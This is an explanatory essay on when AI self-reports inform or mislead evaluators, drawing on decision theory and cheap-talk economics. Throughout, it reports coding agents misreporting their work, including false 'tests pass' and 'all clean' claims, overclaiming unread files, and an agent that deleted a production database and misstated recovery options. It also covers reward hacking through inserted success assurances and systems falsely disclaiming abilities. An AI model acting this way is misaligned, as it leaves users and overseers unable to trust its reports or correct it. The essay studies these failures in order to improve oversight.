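# AI systems' self-reports and the evaluators who cannot check them

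## What a self-report is and when it carries information

A self-report is any statement by an AI system about its own answer, reasoning, confidence, conduct or abilities. Suppose a manager who does not know how to read code or run tests asks a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) to repair a billing program. The agent returns the program with the message "All tests pass." That message is nearly all the evidence she has for deciding whether to use the program. How far she should believe it depends on how often the agent would have written the same words after a failed repair.

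Real cases are often less clear-cut than an outright falsehood. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the fault. In one, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had done all of this, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the developer's proposed change was still full of conflicts. In another, the agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a summary line, and announced "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and the checker can print that summary line alongside error messages. A programmer with time to look could have caught either mistake, but the manager could not.

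An evaluator is the person or model that must judge an AI system's answer, action or character. Language models increasingly do this job, grading other models' work during testing and training, and they face a version of the human evaluator's difficulty in checking self-reports.

### Four kinds of self-report

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, and it can be true in two senses. The reasons may support the answer, and they may be the reasons that produced it, but one can hold without the other. For example, a model might remember the answer to a geometry problem from its training data and then write out a valid proof. The proof supports the answer, but it is false as an account of how the model reached it. That is acceptable to someone marking the answer, but not to someone who wants to know whether the model can do geometry.

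A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, readers tend to take it for a record of how the model reached the answer. It is a true report if the answer depended on the steps in the text and the text omits nothing that drove the answer, such as a hint in the question. A trace that contains an arithmetic error can still meet this standard, because it can correctly report how the model went wrong.

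Stated confidence ("I am 80% sure") needs a different test, since no single outcome can confirm or refute it. The test is calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers the system gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration alone does not help an evaluator much. A system that is right 70% of the time and writes "70%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the evaluator still cannot tell which answers are wrong.

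An account of conduct covers what the system did, such as "I read every file," "I checked this," or "all tests pass." It is true if the system did those things, and a log of its commands will often show whether it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses the log to define overclaiming. An agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The test does not consider the agent's intentions or the quality of the delivered work. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the record without contradicting it. "All clean" was such a claim when the agent wrote it, because the filtered output established only that a check had run.

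For most purposes, it makes sense to leave intention aside when judging a self-report. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a user of Replit's coding agent, complained in posts quoted by TechTarget that the agent had been inventing data and "lying about our unit test." The agent then deleted his production database and told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data by hand and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. That difference would matter a great deal in a colleague, but it matters little to a user deciding how far to trust the agent's next message, who mainly needs to know how often such messages are false.

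### The odds form of Bayes' rule

A report is informative if the system makes it at different rates when its answer is right and when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, and its simplest form uses odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

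The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the report leaves belief where it was, however confident the wording.

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 70 to 30, or about 2.33, before any report. It writes "I checked this" with 95% of its right answers. If it also writes the phrase with 90% of its wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Seeing the phrase then raises the odds to 2.46 and the probability that the answer is right to about 71%. If it writes the phrase with only 30% of its wrong answers, the ratio is about 3.17, the odds rise to 7.39, and the probability rises to about 88%.

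| Per 1,000 answers, 700 of them right | Phrase on 90% of wrong answers | Phrase on 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with the phrase | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 270 | 90 |
| Chance of being right, phrase present | 71% | 88% |
| Chance of being right, phrase absent | 54% | 14% |

The bottom row shows that, in both columns, the absence of the phrase shifts belief further than its presence does. The phrase accompanies nearly every right answer, so its absence suggests a wrong one. Admissions of failure may be similarly informative. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it fits the intuition that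 an admission of failure deserves more belief than a claim of success.

An evaluator who assumes the right-hand column of the table when the left-hand one is true accepts too many answers. Suppose the manager gains 1 unit for every right answer she accepts, loses 4 for every wrong one, and gets nothing for an answer she refuses. She should then accept only answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. With no report, she refuses everything and ends at zero. If the phrase accompanies 30% of wrong answers and she knows it, she accepts the 755 answers that carry it and ends 305 units ahead. If the true rate is 90% and she knows it, she again refuses everything. But if she believes the rate is 30% when it is 90%, she accepts 935 answers, expecting about 12% of them to be wrong when 29% are, and ends 415 units behind where she would have been without the reports.

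She cannot tell from the phrase itself which column she is in. She can learn that only from past answers that someone has checked by other means.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalizes the idea of valuing a report by the decisions it improves. It defines the value of a signal as the gain in expected payoff to an ideal reasoner from having it. The paper proves that if an explanation is computed entirely from a model's input and prediction, an ideal reasoner who already sees both gains nothing from it. Such an explanation can help people only because they are less than ideal reasoners, and it helps them extract what was already in front of them. This is a fair description of an explanation of a chest X-ray reading, for example, but the manager's position is different. The agent's log contains what it ran and what came back, and she has seen none of it.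 An honest account of the agent's conduct could therefore give her information she has no other way to get, which is also why a dishonest account is hard for her to catch.

### Persuasion, information and the answer-only baseline

An evaluator who sees a report may accept more answers. The report has informed the evaluator if acceptance rises more for right answers than for wrong ones, and has merely persuaded them if it rises equally for both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each AI answer they judged accurately, and they accepted more answers as correct when they saw reasoning traces or after-the-fact explanations. That increase alone doesn't show whether participants were informed or persuaded, so the study also reports a rate of false trust.

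A false positive is a wrong answer or failed task that the evaluator accepts. In work on error detectors, the term often means the opposite mistake, a false alarm. Recall is the share of right answers that an evaluator accepts or, when the evaluator is looking for errors, the share of errors it finds. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, agents' reports together with the logs of the work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Its recall was 60%. A detector they built with the same model, based on the patterns of misreporting they had catalogued, reached 87%.

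A report helps if it raises the evaluator's accuracy above the answer-only baseline, which is its accuracy when it sees the task and the answer but no report, and harms if it lowers accuracy below that baseline. Guo and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for explanations their behavioural value, meaning the causal effect of showing an explanation to the people who decide. It is not safe to assume that this effect is positive. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which supplied an explanation, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

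Accuracy can mislead when most answers are right, though. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without reports, and reports raise both figures by 15 points purely by persuasion. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy stays at 70%. On everyday work from the system that is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, so the reports look helpful even though the evaluator now accepts 55% of wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, the reports have done more harm than good. A comparison with the baseline should therefore include the false-positive rate or use a balanced set of answers.

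### Evaluator capability and conflict of interest

Whether a report helps depends on evaluator capability and conflict of interest. Evaluator capability is how well the evaluator tells right from wrong on a task, with and without the report. It varies by task, so the manager may be excellent at judging an invoice but very bad at judging the program that prints it. A conflict of interest is a difference between the correct verdict and the verdict that earns the system a reward, or that the system aims at. A programmer who reads "All tests pass" can run the tests, so a conflict of interest means she has to spend some time checking. The manager can safely rely on the message only if the agent has nothing to gain from her saying yes when the answer should be no. Economists study a related situation called cheap talk, in which a better-informed party with its own interests makes costless statements.

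This kind of conflict can arise without anyone planning it and without the system having any notion of deception. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to further train the system that writes "I checked this" with 30% of its wrong answers. Evaluators approve or reject its answers, and training makes whatever they approve more likely. Because the evaluators have noticed that the phrase tends to accompany right answers, they approve answers containing it more readily, including some wrong ones. Each of these mistaken approvals makes the system slightly more likely to add the phrase to its next wrong answer. The 30% can drift towards 90% while the evaluators trust the phrase as much as they did at the start. This would not happen if evaluators never erred, because they would reject every wrong answer, with or without the phrase. The two variables are therefore not independent, because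 the evaluators' mistakes create the conflict during training.

Yang and colleagues cite two examples from other people's work. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments in which agents act, learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated tool output, which raised its scores from an AI evaluator without making the simulation more accurate. The assistant in a project called SALMON began ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. How well such claims work depends on the evaluator. In a test that Yang and colleagues also cite, fixed persuasive responses with no content relevant to the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 evaluator, though more carefully structured attacks did better.

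In AI research the question goes back to Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, who named it the problem of informed oversight. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates it with a system that writes stories for a human to score. The system may plagiarise, because copying is easier than detecting a copy. One possible remedy is to train it to also output a report that helps the human judge the story. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that a cleverer evaluator is not a complete answer, because the system may still think of things that the evaluator does not. If it solves a Sudoku and hands over part of the solution, an evaluator who solves the puzzle differently may be unable to tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. In that case the system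 can simply report the rest. But if the worry is a secret message hidden in a picture, a short proof can establish that the message is there, while no short proof can establish that it is absent. A commenter on the entry therefore observed that the difficulty is getting the system to give the arguments against its own work. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes a problem with rewarding such arguments directly. If a system is rewarded for approval plus an informative explanation, then wherever a good explanation would lower the approval, it will either withhold the explanation or choose actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good. Researchers have since used formal proofs to study whether another reward scheme can avoid this when the evaluator grading the report is fallible.

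## The theory of advice from a better-informed party with its own interests

An evaluator who knows how a system produces its reports cannot lose, on average, by reading one. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof in 1967, and David Blackwell had already worked out in the early 1950s when one source of evidence is worth at least as much as another to every decision maker. Let $\omega$ be the truth about an answer, $a$ the evaluator's decision and $u(a,\omega)$ her payoff, and let $a^*$ be the decision she would make with no report. After reading a report $r$ she can still choose $a^*$, so she departs from it only when $r$ gives her reason to expect more from another decision. Averaging over all the reports she might receive gives

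$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)\mid r]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)].$$

A single report can still lead an evaluator to accept a wrong answer. But if she knows how the system reports, its reports don't leave her worse off on average, however large the conflict of interest is. For example, if she knows that a system claims success regardless of the truth, she ignores the claim.

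So when reports do harm, one of the proof's assumptions must have failed. Most obviously, the evaluator may have misread the report, like the manager who thought a phrase accompanied 30% of wrong answers when it accompanied 90%. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message, deception by how the audience interprets it, and damage by its consequences. On these definitions, "I checked this" is a lie whenever the system did no checking, but it doesn't deceive an evaluator who knows how often the phrase is false.

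A report can also lead the evaluator to check less. Suppose the manager, with the same payoffs as before, can pay a programmer half a unit to settle whether an answer is right. With no report, she should have every answer checked. Per 1,000 answers, she gains 700 units from the right ones and pays 500 for checks, which leaves her 200 units ahead, and she accepts no wrong answers. Now suppose she also sees whether each answer comes with the phrase that accompanies 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An answer with the phrase is 88% likely to be right. Accepting it unchecked is worth 0.40 units on average, while checking it first is worth 0.38, so she skips the check. Answers without the phrase are so likely to be wrong that she refuses them. She ends up 305 units ahead instead of 200, as Good's result implies, but she now accepts 90 wrong answers instead of none. If the losses from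 those answers fall on other people, the report has done harm even though she read it correctly.

The proof also assumes that how the system reports doesn't depend on what the evaluator does with its reports. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) separates the direct and indirect effects of giving a decision maker better information. If the expert's messages stay the same, better information can only help the decision maker. But it can also change what the expert has an incentive to say, and this indirect effect can hurt the decision maker. Economists have studied the indirect effect for four decades, mostly by extending a single model.

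### The Crawford-Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses advice from a better-informed sender to a receiver whose decision affects them both. In the version that most later papers use, an adviser knows a number $\omega$, such as the quality of a piece of work, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The evaluator picks a score $a$ and loses $(a-\omega)^2$. The adviser loses $(a-\omega-b)^2$, so it does best when the score exceeds $\omega$ by the bias $b$. Both sides know $b$. Sending a message does not add to the adviser's loss, and the evaluator cannot check what the message says.

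Honest reporting fails because, if the evaluator took reports at face value, the adviser would gain by reporting $\omega+b$. An evaluator who expected this would subtract $b$, and the adviser would then gain by reporting $\omega+2b$, and so on without end.

Vague reports can still be credible. Suppose $b=0.12$ and the adviser says either "low", meaning below 0.26, or "high". The evaluator responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser whose work has quality 0.20 would like a score of 0.32. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.31, while "low" falls short by only 0.19, so the adviser does better by truthfully saying "low". At exactly 0.26, the adviser would like a score of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from either midpoint, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The cutoff has to be 0.26 because, with any other cutoff, an adviser close to it would gain by sending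 the wrong message.

The same reasoning fixes every cut when there are more than two messages. Write the cuts as $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$. An adviser at $t_i$ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

$$(t_i+b)-\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}=\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}-(t_i+b).$$

This simplifies to $t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})+4b$, so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. Since the lengths must add up to 1, the lowest interval has length

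$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

This has to be positive, which limits the number of intervals. The largest possible number is

$$N(b)=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use this formula as a yardstick for language models, which turn out to reveal much more than the theory predicts.

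Within an interval of length $\ell$, the evaluator's mean squared error is $\ell^2/12$, and the truth falls in that interval with probability $\ell$. Her overall error is therefore the sum of $\ell^3/12$ over the intervals.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Their lengths | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 |
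| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

The bottom row also gives the error with no report. At $b=0.08$ the evaluator is typically off by about 0.16 (the square root of 0.026), compared with 0.29 if she hears nothing. The tiny lowest interval contributes little to this improvement. With the same bias and only two intervals, of 0.34 and 0.66, the error would be 0.027 instead of 0.026. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, the lower of two intervals would have no length, so the evaluator learns nothing from any message.

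The intervals are shortest at the bottom of the scale, so unfavourable reports are more precise than favourable ones. An adviser that benefits from high scores has little reason to fake a very low one. This fits the results in *AgentSWE*, where all the false reports were claims of completion.

The lost information also hurts the adviser. Its expected loss is the evaluator's error plus $b^2$, or about 0.033 at $b=0.08$. If it could commit to reporting honestly, it would lose only $b^2$, or 0.006. The two sides cannot reach that outcome by talk alone, because the adviser would always gain by slightly distorting its next report.

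These figures are the best that any equilibrium allows. There is also always an equilibrium in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the evaluator ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the adviser learned the truth. Their theorem on the interval structure still holds, but its proof needed a repair, which Kono and Kandori (2021) provide in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. In laboratory studies cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, people conveyed less as interests diverged, as the model predicts, but often more than it allows.

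Repeated dealings might restore honesty, since an adviser caught exaggerating loses its reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines this with a user who can either do a task herself or pay an AI agent to try it. Suppose success is worth 10 units to her, doing the task herself costs 4, and the agent's fee is 1. She should delegate only if the agent is at least 70% likely to succeed. The agent knows its chances and reports them as high or low. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds, and the user doesn't know whether it always reports honestly or reports whatever maximises its fees.

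They prove that in the two-period version of this game, honest reporting by the fee-maximising agent is never an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so an agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. An agent may even understate its chances, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. The user learns how well an agent performs only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can avoid revealing this by discouraging her from delegating.

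Checking the answers afterwards may not be enough either. Backus and Little (2018) study experts who care about seeming competent and who face some questions that have no answer. In their model, the threat of being found wrong never leads an expert to say "I don't know". An expert can be led to say it if the evaluator will later learn whether the question was answerable, because she can then catch an expert who answered an unanswerable one. For someone testing an AI system, this suggests including some questions she knows are unanswerable.

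### Evaluators who already know something

Moreno de Barreda gives a small example in which a more knowledgeable evaluator receives worse advice, even though she may seem harder to fool. The truth is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants a decision 1/3 above the truth. If the evaluator has no other information, the expert admits when the truth is 0 and otherwise says only "not 0". The evaluator responds with 0 or 3/4, and her mean squared error is 1/24, or about 0.042. The message "not 0" is credible because when the truth is 0 the expert wants a decision of 1/3, which is closer to 0 than to 3/4.

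Suppose the evaluator now has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, whatever the truth is. The expert knows that the evaluator has the signal but not what it shows. If the truth is 0 and the expert falsely says "not 0", the signal will probably point to 0, and the evaluator will settle on the lower of the two remaining values. She chooses 1/2 with probability 0.7 and 0.65 otherwise. Both are much closer to what the expert wants than 3/4 was, so the expert now gains by lying and the evaluator can no longer believe the message. She must rely on her signal alone, and her error rises to 6/85, or about 0.071. She would do better if she could promise not to consult the signal, but nobody would believe her, because she always gains by consulting it once the expert has spoken.

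Moreno de Barreda's general results keep the uniform state and squared losses from above, and assume that the noise in the evaluator's signal is symmetric around the truth with a single smooth peak. She considers equilibria in which the expert reports an interval. For any such signal, the expert conveys nothing once the bias exceeds some threshold below 1/4. If the bias is between that threshold and 1/4, an evaluator without a signal would still have learned something from the expert. For any bias, however small, the expert conveys nothing if the evaluator's signal is precise enough.

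The evaluator's signal has two opposing effects in the proof. It moves her decision towards the truth, which makes exaggeration less likely to overshoot and therefore more tempting. But it also makes her response harder to predict, particularly after a vague message, which a risk-averse expert dislikes. Moreno de Barreda shows that the temptation outweighs the risk enough to stop communication in these cases. If the noise is uniform, a more precise signal always reduces communication. With normally distributed noise and a bias of 0.05, the expert uses three intervals when the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.19, two when it is between 0.09 and 0.19, and none below that.

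An evaluator who loses the expert's advice can still be better off if its own information is accurate enough. At a bias of 0.05, an ignorant evaluator who hears the expert's three intervals has a mean squared error of 0.0159. An evaluator whose own signal has a standard deviation of 0.09 can achieve 0.0081 by following that signal alone. The evaluator risks being worse off when its own information is accurate enough to spoil the advice but not accurate enough to replace it.

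*Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014) reaches a milder conclusion about a different kind of knowledge. In Lai's model, the decision maker can tell only whether the truth lies above or below a private threshold. This knowledge makes her less sensitive to the expert's message, and the expert responds with more biased advice. For some thresholds, she ends up worse off than if she knew nothing. In Lai's examples with a moderately biased expert, however, the information is always worth getting if she must decide whether to get it before learning her threshold.

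*Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) describes a case in which the evaluator's own knowledge improves the advice she receives. Her signal is exactly right with probability $q$ and pure noise otherwise, and she cannot tell which. The adviser's message helps her judge the signal. If the two agree, she relies on the signal more, and if they conflict, she ignores it and follows the message.

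The adviser with $b=0.12$ whose work lies right at the cut of 0.26 illustrates why this encourages honesty. Suppose $q$ is one half and the evaluator's signal happens to be exact. If the adviser says "low", the message agrees with the signal and the evaluator's score rises from 0.13 to about 0.23, closer to the 0.38 that the adviser wants. If the adviser says "high", the message contradicts the signal, so the evaluator ignores the signal and gives 0.63 as before. Honesty is now more attractive, while exaggeration overshoots by as much as it did before. The cut can therefore move up, which makes the intervals more equal and the messages more informative.

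Ishida and Shimizu prove that for any $q$ above zero, there is an equilibrium with more informative messages than an ignorant evaluator could get, even at $b=0.25$, where an ignorant evaluator would get no informative messages. Raising $q$ always helps while it is small, but when $q$ is close to 1 and the bias is large, raising it further can make the messages less informative. Moreno de Barreda describes a later paper by the same two economists, from 2016, in which there are only two possible states and both sides have imperfect signals. In that model, an expert and a decision maker who are equally well informed cannot communicate at all in equilibrium.

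So a more expert evaluator does not always receive better advice, and the kind of expertise seems to matter as much as the amount. A reviewer who can roughly judge the quality of every piece of work resembles Moreno de Barreda's evaluator, who blends her own estimate with the adviser's report. A reviewer who knows some answers exactly, but isn't sure which ones, is closer to the evaluator in Ishida and Shimizu's model. She also cannot easily fix the problem by telling the adviser what she knows before asking. Chen (2009) finds that a partly informed decision maker who speaks first cannot credibly reveal her information, and so gains little from a two-way conversation.

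All of these advisers want to push the decision in a known direction. An AI system may instead be rewarded for seeming better informed than a rival, as when a person compares two chatbots' answers and picks one. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model this with an expert who knows the truth, a quack who knows nothing, and a judge who must choose between them. The truth lies between −1 and 1, and the judge's private signal is off by at most $\varepsilon$. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert reports the truth regardless of how much the judge knows. The judge identifies the expert whenever the quack's answer is inconsistent with her signal. When both answers are consistent with it, she has to lean towards the more extreme one, because otherwise the quack would do better by giving safe, moderate answers.

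In this model, better-informed judges learn the truth more often. The probability is $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/3$, which is 77% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and 33% when it is 1. But the less-informed judge starts with more uncertainty, and the two answers reduce the variance of her estimate by 0.10, compared with 0.016 for the better-informed judge. Which judge benefits more therefore depends on whether the goal is to know the exact answer or to be roughly right.

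### Evaluators who take reports at face value

The evaluators so far have all known the adviser's incentives and corrected for them. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study an upwardly biased adviser when misreporting harms the adviser or when some evaluators are naive. In their model, reports can be inflated and still fully revealing, because an evaluator who knows how much each report is inflated can subtract that amount and recover the truth. This does not work when misreporting does the adviser no harm and the evaluator is sophisticated, because the adviser can always inflate a little more. Naive evaluators are misled by the inflated figure, but their presence limits the inflation, since too high a figure could push them beyond even what the adviser wants.

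In the basic model, an evaluator who believes every report can do better than a fully rational one. Suppose an adviser with $b=0.08$ knows she will believe him and therefore reports $\omega+0.08$. Her squared error is at most 0.0064, about a quarter of the 0.026 that a fully rational evaluator suffers in the best equilibrium at the same bias. She receives the adviser's precise knowledge with only a small constant error. She would do better with no report only if the bias exceeded about 0.29.

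This comparison assumes that the adviser wants a decision close to the right one, so it should not reassure anyone who evaluates AI systems. If evaluators reward a system every time they accept its answer, it gains even when the answer is completely wrong. With the payoffs from the billing example, a manager who believed every claim of success from such a system would accept all 1,000 answers and end with a net loss of 500 units.

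Even a rational evaluator can end up in much the same position as a trusting one if the decision is complicated enough. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an evaluator who learned the adviser's preferred score could work out the truth by subtracting the known bias. Aybas and Callander (2023) point out that real advice rarely works like this, since a patient who hears a single diagnosis does not gain the doctor's expertise. In the later version, *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (2024), they study a decision maker who has many possible actions and does not know how most of them would turn out. They find an equilibrium in which the expert gets the outcome she would have chosen with full authority over the decision. This outcome is efficient, meaning no other would be better for both sides, but it favours the expert.

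Much of what AI systems produce seems closer to this description than to a number between 0 and 1. A programmer may receive a patch that suits the system's interests slightly better than her own. She learns that this patch works, but not what other possible patches would have done, so she cannot correct for the system's bias by subtracting it.

### Claims that the evaluator can check

In the models above, the adviser cannot prove anything it says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this tradition with one that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which the informed party may withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an agent can prove the quality of its work, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and always gains from a higher score. If every agent stayed silent, the evaluator would give each of them the average, 0.5. Agents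 with work above 0.5 would then gain by proving it. The agents still silent would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would also come forward, and so on down the scale. In the end, every agent except the worst reveals its quality, and the evaluator can treat silence as a sign of the worst work.

Economists call this unravelling. It can happen even when the conflict of interest is large. Here the agent wants the highest score whatever it deserves, and in the cheap-talk model the evaluator would then learn nothing. Unravelling does require that proof takes no effort or money to provide, that the evaluator knows the agent has it, and that she treats silence sceptically. If an agent might have run no tests, its silence about test results doesn't have to mean that they were bad, and unravelling can stop early. The evaluator must also be able to recognise proof. A full test log would be proof to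 a programmer but not to the manager, who can't tell whether the agent made it up.

Evaluator capability has a different role here than it did earlier. An evaluator who roughly knows the answer may get worse advice, but one who can check a claim turns cheap talk into evidence, even if she could never have produced the answer herself.

Checking usually takes time, so an evaluator may be able to check only part of what a system claims. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein analysed this problem in 2004. In their model, a speaker always wants a request accepted. The listener should accept it only if two facts about it are good enough in combination, but can check only one of them. To see what the speaker's claim can add, suppose a piece of software has independent reliability and security scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the evaluator should accept it only if the two add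 up to at least 1.

If she always checks reliability and accepts when it is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision 1/4 of the time. If she instead lets the system choose which score she checks, and accepts only if that score is at least 2/3, the system will choose its higher score. She accepts wrongly when one score is at least 2/3 but the other is too low to bring the total to 1, which happens with probability 1/9. She refuses wrongly when both scores are below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, which happens with probability 1/18, so her total error rate falls to 1/6.

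The system's statement about where to look is entirely self-interested, but it still helps the evaluator because she has raised her acceptance threshold to allow for that. Most of the improvement comes from rejecting good software less often. The share of good software she rejects falls from 25% to 11%, while the share of bad software she accepts falls only from 25% to 22%. If she let the system choose where to look but kept the threshold at 1/2, she would accept all of the good software but also half of the bad.

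### Claiming an ability and disclaiming one

Systems also make claims about what they can do, and claims of ability are easier to test than claims of inability. Suppose a system claims that it can tell photographs of genuine banknotes from photographs of forgeries. An evaluator who can tell them apart herself shows it one of each, separately. If the two photographs look the same to the system, it has to give the same answer both times, and one of the answers will be wrong. Now suppose the system claims that it cannot tell them apart, and its answers fit that claim. The evaluator still has no evidence that the claim is true, because a system that could tell them apart might have given the same answers.

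In *What Lies Beyond Perception* (preprint, October 2026), Mahran states this asymmetry as a theorem. He represents each system or evaluator by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups so that it cannot tell apart the inputs within a group. His key assumption is that behaviour depends only on which group an input falls in. A system must therefore treat inputs in the same group identically, and it may, but need not, treat inputs in different groups differently.

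The result concerns a system that chooses its self-reports strategically. If the system falsely claims that it can tell two inputs apart, an evaluator who can tell them apart can refute the claim by testing the system on both. No behavioural test is guaranteed to refute a false claim that it can't tell them apart, because the system can behave exactly as if the claim were true.

The half about refuting false claims of ability requires that the evaluator can tell the inputs apart, tries both, and uses a test in which no single reply is acceptable for both. The system must also give the same reply whenever it gets the same input, and carry no memory from one test to the next. If its replies are partly random, it might pass by luck, but Mahran shows that the chance of passing on both inputs is at most 1/4, and at most $4^{-m}$ if the evaluator tries each of them $m$ times. The half about disclaimers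 shows that matching behaviour is possible in principle, but not that any actual system would behave this way or could work out how to. An imperfect match might expose the system, and the result doesn't cover evidence from sources other than its behaviour.

Telling inputs apart requires much less than doing a task well. A system that copies its input back distinguishes every input from every other without necessarily understanding any of them. Mahran's bound carries over to competence in only one direction. A system that cannot distinguish two questions with different answers will get at least one wrong, but it may still get both wrong if it can distinguish them. His partitions are also all-or-nothing, and he leaves open how far the results extend to systems that distinguish some inputs only faintly or some of the time.

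How much the evaluator can refute depends on what she can perceive. In one of Mahran's examples, an evaluator looks only at the final answers of worked solutions. One system reads both the reasoning and the answer, while another reads only the answer, and their replies can look identical to her. She can catch a system that misreads an 8 as a 3, but she cannot test a claim to have checked the reasoning. A second evaluator who looks only at the reasoning would make that claim testable.

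An honest system has a related problem describing its own limits. If it cannot distinguish two inputs and receives them separately, its self-report must be the same for both, so it cannot detect from those inputs that it is missing something. It can report tasks it has failed, but it may need a more discerning evaluator to point out distinctions it has never made.

Disclaimers matter most when a developer wants to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran concludes that an argument for this from behaviour alone must assume that the system cooperated with the tests. The sceptical reading that makes unravelling work does not remove the need for this assumption. An evaluator can treat silence about good test results as a bad sign because an agent with good results could have shown them. But a system that lacks an ability has no behaviour that could prove it, so an evaluator who presumed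 the worst would reach the same verdict about an honest, weak system as about a capable one that denied its ability.

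## Experiments on how language models report when honesty costs them

Two 2026 preprints test how language models report when their interests differ from the reader's. Both create this conflict in the prompt and measure how much a reader could still learn from the model's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models revealed nearly everything they knew. Arghal and colleagues found that a model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail.

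### A scoring game with a known bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the adviser in the Crawford-Sobel game. In each call, the model received the true value $\omega$, the bias $b$ and both sides' payoffs, and was asked to write one short message. The study made 39,569 calls across five biases from 0 to 0.12. To measure how informative the messages were, the researchers divided the scale into 20 equal bands and calculated normalised mutual information, which is 1 if a reader can always tell from the message which band the truth is in, and 0 if the message gives no information about the band.

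| Bias $b$ | Information in the models' messages | Information in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls. As the theory predicts, the messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, but they always conveyed far more than any equilibrium allows.

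Most messages were just a number, the true value plus the bias. If the true value was 0.20 and the bias was 0.12, the typical message would be "0.32". It made little difference whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or that honest communication was important.

A reader can learn a lot from such a message even though the number is wrong. The table shows the average squared losses at $b=0.12$, ignoring that some inflated numbers exceed 1.

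| What happens at $b=0.12$ | Evaluator's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser sends $\omega+b$, evaluator subtracts $b$ | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Adviser sends $\omega+b$, evaluator believes it | 0.0144 | 0 |
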